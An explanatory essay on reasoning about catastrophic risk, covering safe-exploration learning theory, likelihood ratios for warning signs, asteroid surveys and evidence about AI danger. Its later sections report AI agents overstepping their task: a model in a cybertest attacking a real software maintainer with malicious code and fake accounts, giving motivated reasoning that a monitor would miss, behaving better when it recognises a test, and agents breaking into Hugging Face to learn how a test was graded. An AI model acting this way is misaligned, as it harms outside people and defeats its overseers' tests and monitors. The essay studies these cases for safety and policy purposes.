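The theorem applies only to agents that must become optimal in every environment, so not all curious agents are bound to make a fatal error. An agent that maximises its expected reward can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns half a point, and another might start earning a full point at some unknown time. An agent that tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing becomes 99% sure that the action will never earn a point, and never tries it again.

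A learner that tries to avoid fatal errors without ever making one is only as safe as its initial beliefs. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* with two options, one of which gave a reward more often. In risky worlds, choosing that option could also lose the learner 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, a learner that began 99% sure its world was safe suffered that loss in 65% of runs. A learner that planned for the worst case suffered it in 4%, as did one with accurate beliefs.

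When 99% of worlds were safe, the cautious learner never suffered the large loss, but its median regret was about 40 points. A learner with accurate beliefs had a median regret of 0.4 points and suffered the large loss in 1.5% of runs. Planning for the worst therefore protects well against a bad prior, but greatly increases regret if the prior was right. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad the loss is, and a loss of 1,000 points is mild compared with extinction.

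### Learning with no one to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replaced the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the learner either follows an existing plan or abstains and earns zero. The plan works in familiar situations but can go arbitrarily badly in others. Abstaining is safe, but the learner doesn't find out what the plan would have done.

A learner that tries the plan at the start, whatever the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if the average distance between new situations and familiar ones is infinite, as the average size of wars appeared to be in Cirillo and Taleb's data. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, caution can't guarantee good results either, because trying the plan could be ruinous and always abstaining might mean giving up a benefit in every round.

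Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can learn when some situations are closer to familiar ones than others are. It tries the plan only within a limited region around the familiar situations, and stops using it in any part of that region where the results are clearly bad. Mistakes there can do only limited harm. This resembles staged deployment, in which airlines begin with a small fleet. The algorithm requires a starting point known to be safe, and losses that grow gradually with distance from it. The second condition is doubtful for many unsurvivable risks. If a large enough bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, smaller tests might have done no unusual damage.

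### Who can advise a society?

No one can learn to avoid human extinction by living through it, but the mentor in these models doesn't need that experience, only a safe way of acting. Cohen and colleagues point out that mentors may avoid some dangerous actions simply because those actions are complicated and unfamiliar. The same mentors might not recognise the danger if someone proposed such an action, so people can be safe to imitate but unreliable judges of new ideas.

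A society can use its established practices as a mentor of this kind. Our ancestors never engineered a pandemic, and we can safely imitate them in that, even though they could not have explained why. We can learn from them how to live without a new technology, but not how to use it safely.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a learner that stays close to precedent. It considers its most probable models of the world, enough to cover perhaps 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor might do much better. If the learner is pessimistic enough, it will almost certainly never be the first to cause an unprecedented event, but the mentor might still cause one. For example, a society that followed this rule in 1945 would have left the decision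 about the first nuclear test to its physicists, who had no experience of nuclear explosions either.

Experts can advise from theory where nobody has experience, but the theorems don't protect a learner from a mentor's mistakes. If a mentor is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps, a learner with zero regret still has only a 37% chance of surviving. The algorithms can also spread a mentor's wrong answer by reusing it in similar situations without asking again. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. That seems right, but someone still has to judge whether the mentor is safe, and the designers of Castle Bravo, who misjudged its yield, were the experts anyone else would have asked.

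Kosoy's main theorem requires less of the mentor in one respect: the mentor must never enter a trap, but needs only some chance of taking the best action in each state. The learner can then outperform the mentor by finding the best of the safe actions. This suggests that a society could do well with cautious advisers who are mediocre at everything else. However, it is very hard to check that all of an adviser's actions are safe when nobody has faced the hazard before.

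A society also differs from these learners because many people can make the fatal mistake. Suppose each of 20 governments has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a global catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. Over 50 years, that makes 1,000 opportunities for failure, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is again 37%. If perfect mentors eliminated the risk from 19 of the governments, the chance would rise to 95%, with the remaining 5% risk coming from the one government without a mentor.

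People can also learn from harm they survive, a source of knowledge that the mentor models leave out. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues mention someone who survives serious food poisoning and becomes more careful about food. Societies can learn from near misses and smaller disasters in the same way, but only if the hazard does some harm, or gives some other early sign, before it becomes fatal.

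## What would count as evidence before a catastrophe?

If a hazard gives an early sign, people have some time to act, but they still have to decide what the sign means. A proxy indicator is a sign people use to judge a danger they can't safely observe. For example, inspectors who want to know whether a country is building a nuclear weapon look for unusual purchases of equipment.

### How informative is a sign?

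A useful sign is more probable if the danger is real than if it is not, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. Suppose a sign appears with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. Seeing it multiplies the odds of danger by

0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6

and looking for it without finding it multiplies them by

0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.44

Now suppose the danger can hide the sign, as a government might by buying its equipment through front companies. If concealment cuts the 0.6 to 0.15, the absence of the sign multiplies the odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.9, or 0.94. Someone who began with a 10% probability of danger would end up here:

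| | Sign seen | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| Danger can't hide the sign | 40% | 4.7% |
| Danger can hide the sign | 14% | 9.5% |

If real dangers are likely to be concealed, failing to find the warning sign should provide almost no reassurance. Finding it is also weaker evidence of danger than it would be without concealment, because concealment makes real alarms rare but leaves false alarms just as common.

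A sign that almost never appears by accident can still be strong evidence when a danger is concealed. If its probability without the danger were 0.01 instead of 0.1, seeing it would multiply the odds of danger by 15, and not seeing it would multiply them by only 0.86. So when a danger can be concealed, it makes sense to look for signs that harmless systems hardly ever produce, and to treat their absence as weak evidence of safety.

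### Choosing signs in advance

People who go looking for signs after the fact can nearly always find one. Suppose there are 20 possible signs, each with the probabilities in the first example and independent of the others. Even if there is no danger, at least one of them will appear 88% of the time. If the danger is real, at least one is practically certain. The discovery that "there was a sign" therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.14. Someone who had named a single sign beforehand and then saw it could use the full factor of 6. (Reporting all 20 results would be better still, since a real danger should produce about 12 signs and no danger about two.)

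Naming signs in advance also stops people from treating every result as evidence for the same conclusion. A worried person might regard an AI model that misbehaves in a test as dangerous, and one that behaves well as clever enough to recognise the test. Either interpretation may be right for a particular model, but the two results can't both raise the probability of danger. The possible estimates after a test have to average out to the estimate before it, so anyone who would be more worried after either result should have been more worried already.

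A sign can also lose its value once someone has a reason to make it disappear. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them to steer policy. Suppose a company trains its models until the sign is ten times rarer, without affecting the underlying danger. The probability of seeing the sign falls from 0.6 to 0.06 if the danger is real, and from 0.1 to 0.01 if it isn't. Seeing the sign is still equally strong evidence of danger, but not seeing it now multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95 instead of 0.44.

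AI companies report results on various tests of whether their models behave as intended. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, notes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Scores can also rise because models become more capable in general. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected general capability.

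### Counting asteroids

Asteroid surveys avoid most of these problems, because astronomers can directly count the asteroids that could hit Earth. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. By 2011 astronomers had found 911 of them, or 93% of the 981 that NASA estimated to exist. None of the known ones is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

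If a large asteroid were on course to hit Earth, there would be about a 93% chance that it was already on the list. No listed asteroid is on such a course, which multiplies the odds of an impact by about 0.07. That is much more reassuring than a factor of 0.44 or 0.94. Asteroids of this size hit Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, so the risk before the survey is about 1 in 5,000 per century. After the survey, it is about 1 in 70,000.

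Astronomers can also check the 93% estimate with a new survey. If the survey finds 100 large asteroids and 93 are already on the list, the list is probably about 93% complete. This works only if the new survey can detect the kinds of asteroid that older surveys missed, such as those that stay close to the Sun in the sky. But astronomers don't have to allow for deliberate concealment, because asteroids don't react to being observed.

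The surveys are much less complete for smaller asteroids. Astronomers found 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It seemed to be 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had some chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance passed 1% in late January 2025, reached 3.1% on February 18, and had fallen to 0.004% by February 24.

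A good estimate normally behaves this way, although many people saw a false alarm that astronomers had to retract. At first, astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a very long strip of space that included the Earth on the day in question. If every position on the strip is equally likely and the strip is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%. The chance drops to almost nothing if further observations shorten the strip again and leave the Earth outside it.

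If the estimates are calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3.1% chance of impact will miss. A rise in the estimate is no reason to expect another rise. An asteroid at 1% has at most about a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 3%, because the estimate has to average 1% over everything that might happen next.

### The evidence dilemma

For AI, nobody has a list of causes to count, and people disagree about what to do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

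Part of the difficulty is that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

Some people want strong evidence before governments do anything drastic. Casper and colleagues quote several of them, including 17 researchers who argue that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

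This view has considerable merit. A government rule aimed at the wrong danger can stay in force for years and take up the attention of the people who might have found the right danger. Casado's test also fits the arithmetic of proxy indicators. If criminals could have done the same damage with a search engine, their use of AI is weak evidence that AI made the world more dangerous.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is not a fair sample. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A lack of written warnings is therefore weak evidence that a company's engineers saw nothing wrong. Much of the research also depends on the industry.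 In one study, most of the computer science professors had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and note that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that their article did not list. The article was later updated to note that several had unlisted affiliations. The comparison seems the weakest part of the reply. A company facing regulation would probably ask for more evidence whether or not its product was dangerous, so the request is little evidence either way.

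Casper and colleagues argue, more usefully, that the answer depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and they accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone those. Process rules, of which they list 15, govern how developers work. A government might, for example, make companies register their largest models, let outsiders assess the risks, or protect employees who report problems. Such rules are usually cheaper and they produce evidence, so ignorance is a reason to adopt them sooner. Companies might object that this evidence could lead to stricter rules later, but it would do so only if people found it persuasive.

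This addresses one half of the dilemma but leaves open what governments should do when evidence arrives and is still ambiguous, as much of the evidence from 2026 has been.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Anthropic's own model Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs, leaving one in the other 79 runs.

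In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that the attack did no real harm.

The incident is strong evidence against the view that Mythos 5 reliably stays within the limits of its task. If it overstepped them in only one run out of 100, and the runs were independent, the chance of it doing so in nine or more of 43 runs would be less than one in a billion. All 43 runs used the same challenge, so they count for much less than 43 independent tests, but the likelihood ratio is still large.

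The attack is much weaker evidence about whether the model has hidden aims of its own. A model that was only trying to finish its task might well have acted this way. If anything, the attack's clumsiness and conspicuousness probably favour that explanation, because a model secretly working towards something worse would have had a reason to avoid attention.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then replayed the attack in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the task just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, so they edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with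 all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

When the researchers separately asked the model about the same situation, about four additions were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A safety test made up of direct questions would have been nearly useless here, because the model could give the right answer whether or not it was about to attack. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after the kind of summary that led them, when asked, to say an attack would do real harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

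Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For example, it argued that the maintainer was also an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, although they had no access to the details of the model's training.

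This matters for monitoring because some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of danger. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5, and its monitor would probably have missed it because the reasoning made the model's actions look acceptable. Signs of danger can therefore stay hidden even when no one, and no model, intends to deceive.

### When a model recognises the test

To see whether the attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it held back:

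| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
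| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, which a more capable model might overcome. OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did try to deliver the code in some runs. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged that an attack would be wrong, which is more reassuring if its reasoning can be trusted.

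Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also seem much better at recognising when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the change, but AISI's researchers say only that they can't confidently credit the training.

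Suppose a newer model is no better than Mythos 5 and would attack 60% of the time, except that it always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will attack in 6% of them, and its chance of getting through 100 scenarios without an attack is about 1 in 500. For an even chance of a clean record, it would have to recognise nearly 99% of them. That rate would be hard to reach, so a score of zero is some evidence of real improvement. But one automated process produced all 100 scenarios, so a model that can recognise one might recognise almost all of them. A likelihood ratio of two or three in favour of real improvement seems about right, which is much weaker evidence than a fall from 60% to zero suggests.

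Bad behaviour in a test is also harder to interpret if the model thinks nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating such behaviour as important evidence. A model that is harmless only when it recognises that a situation is real is not very safe, because models can get this wrong. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated, and some models have said they were in a simulation during ordinary use.

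### What a company's risk report can show

AI companies now publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also argues that they are very unlikely to be misaligned (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) in a severe and pervasive way that nobody has noticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

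METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

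That last doubt largely determines what the report is worth as evidence. If its methods might well have missed a serious problem, a reassuring report was fairly likely to appear either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would publish such a report with probability 0.9 if the risk is low and 0.6 if it is high. The report then favours low risk by only 1.5 to 1. METR's agreement doesn't add as much as a separate investigation would, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. (Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.)

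Evidence of limited abilities is stronger. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated attack can't do so in secret either, whatever its aims. But this evidence goes out of date with each new model, and it depends on the model not hiding what it can do.

In an earlier review, in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from another model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of use by a great many people are a severe test for faults that appear at random. But if a model would misbehave only when it had a good chance of succeeding, those weeks may have hardly tested it.

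### A threshold and an expectation

Anthropic's report also covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself, so that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has time to study them. Ordinary tests have become poor indicators of this risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with an earlier report, found that Anthropic's models scored so high on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer tell them apart. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They knew the models well, but they worked for the same company and had seen much of the same evidence, so their answers were far from independent.

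METR then examined the question with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. Readers can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings.

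On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

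The company's statement alone would be modest evidence of acceleration. A firm that is about to sell shares benefits from seeming to make rapid progress, and its lawyers will want to disclose every risk, so it might say something similar even if the speed-up were small. METR had less reason to exaggerate and had seen the data. Together, the two probably favour a substantial acceleration over a negligible one by something like five or ten to one. They are much weaker evidence of an eventual catastrophe, because faster research doesn't show how dangerous very capable AI would be.

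For a danger of this kind, it helps if a company can meet a threshold by expecting a dramatic acceleration, because if Anthropic had to wait until it observed one, its models might already be building their successors. The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation against anything until later. Cotra thinks that most companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that people most need far more published evidence. If outside evaluators published their evidence as well as their conclusions, other scientists could judge whether the evaluators had reasoned well.

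### Will the signs keep coming?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the signs of 2026 might be reassuring, because they came before any disaster. Besides the AISI case, they discuss an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. In their view, "rogue" behaviour became widely known while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. They take this as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis.

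The incidents count against a catastrophe that comes with no earlier sign of any kind. It is less clear that we can learn much from them about the future. People who expect warnings to continue would predict that clumsy agents appear first, but so would people who expect later agents to be better at hiding. Seeing clumsy agents first therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 and does little to help us choose between the two views. We also know only about the incidents that someone detected, and those will tend to involve agents that hid badly.

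Kapoor and Narayanan also list what they got wrong. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents, and they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. Evidence changed their recommendations before a catastrophe occurred. They now call for urgent action on cyberattacks, though they still think that AI companies should put more effort into controlling agents than into changing the agents' aims.

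### When to wait for more evidence

More evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 15. It is worth taking if the probability of danger is above 1 in 15, or 6.7%, so someone who puts the danger at 10% would take it now. But suppose a test is available for the sign in the first example, the one that the danger can't hide. If the sign is absent, the probability drops to 4.7% and the precaution is no longer worthwhile. Someone who starts at 10% should expect to see the sign 15% of the time, so the expected cost of testing before deciding is

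0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.047 × 15 ≈ 0.75

compared with 1 for acting at once. The test is therefore worth about a quarter of a unit if the result comes immediately.

A delay reduces that value. Let *h* be the chance that the disaster happens during the wait, if the danger is real. The expected loss from waiting is then about 0.75 + 0.84*h*, which is below 1 when *h* is less than about 30%. So for this test and these stakes, even a fairly risky delay would be worthwhile.

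If the danger can hide the sign, the answer changes, because the test would leave the probability at either 14% or 9.5%. Both are above 6.7%, so the person should take the precaution whatever the result, and waiting for the test is worse than acting now. The same is true of the better test if the loss is 1,000 units instead of 15, because the precaution would then be worth taking at any probability above 0.1%.

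For the largest losses, then, hardly any realistic test of the danger would justify delaying the precaution. That conclusion assumes that the precaution works and costs only 1 unit, which is often the weaker part of the argument. A long ban on a technology could cost a great deal, and might fail if some countries ignored it. In such cases, testing whether the precaution works may be a better use of time than gathering more evidence of the danger. Cheap, reversible measures need much less evidence, particularly if they also reveal more about the risk, as many process rules would.

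S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company play down the dangers of smoking, later said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The word "always" goes too far, because in February 2025 it was reasonable to wait for more observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 before building a spacecraft to deflect it. The possible impact was nearly eight years away, and astronomers knew that a few more weeks of observation would probably settle most of the uncertainty about whether it would hit. There is no such timetable for AI, and companies often release a new model before outsiders have finished studying the last one, so some of the evidence no longer applies when it arrives.
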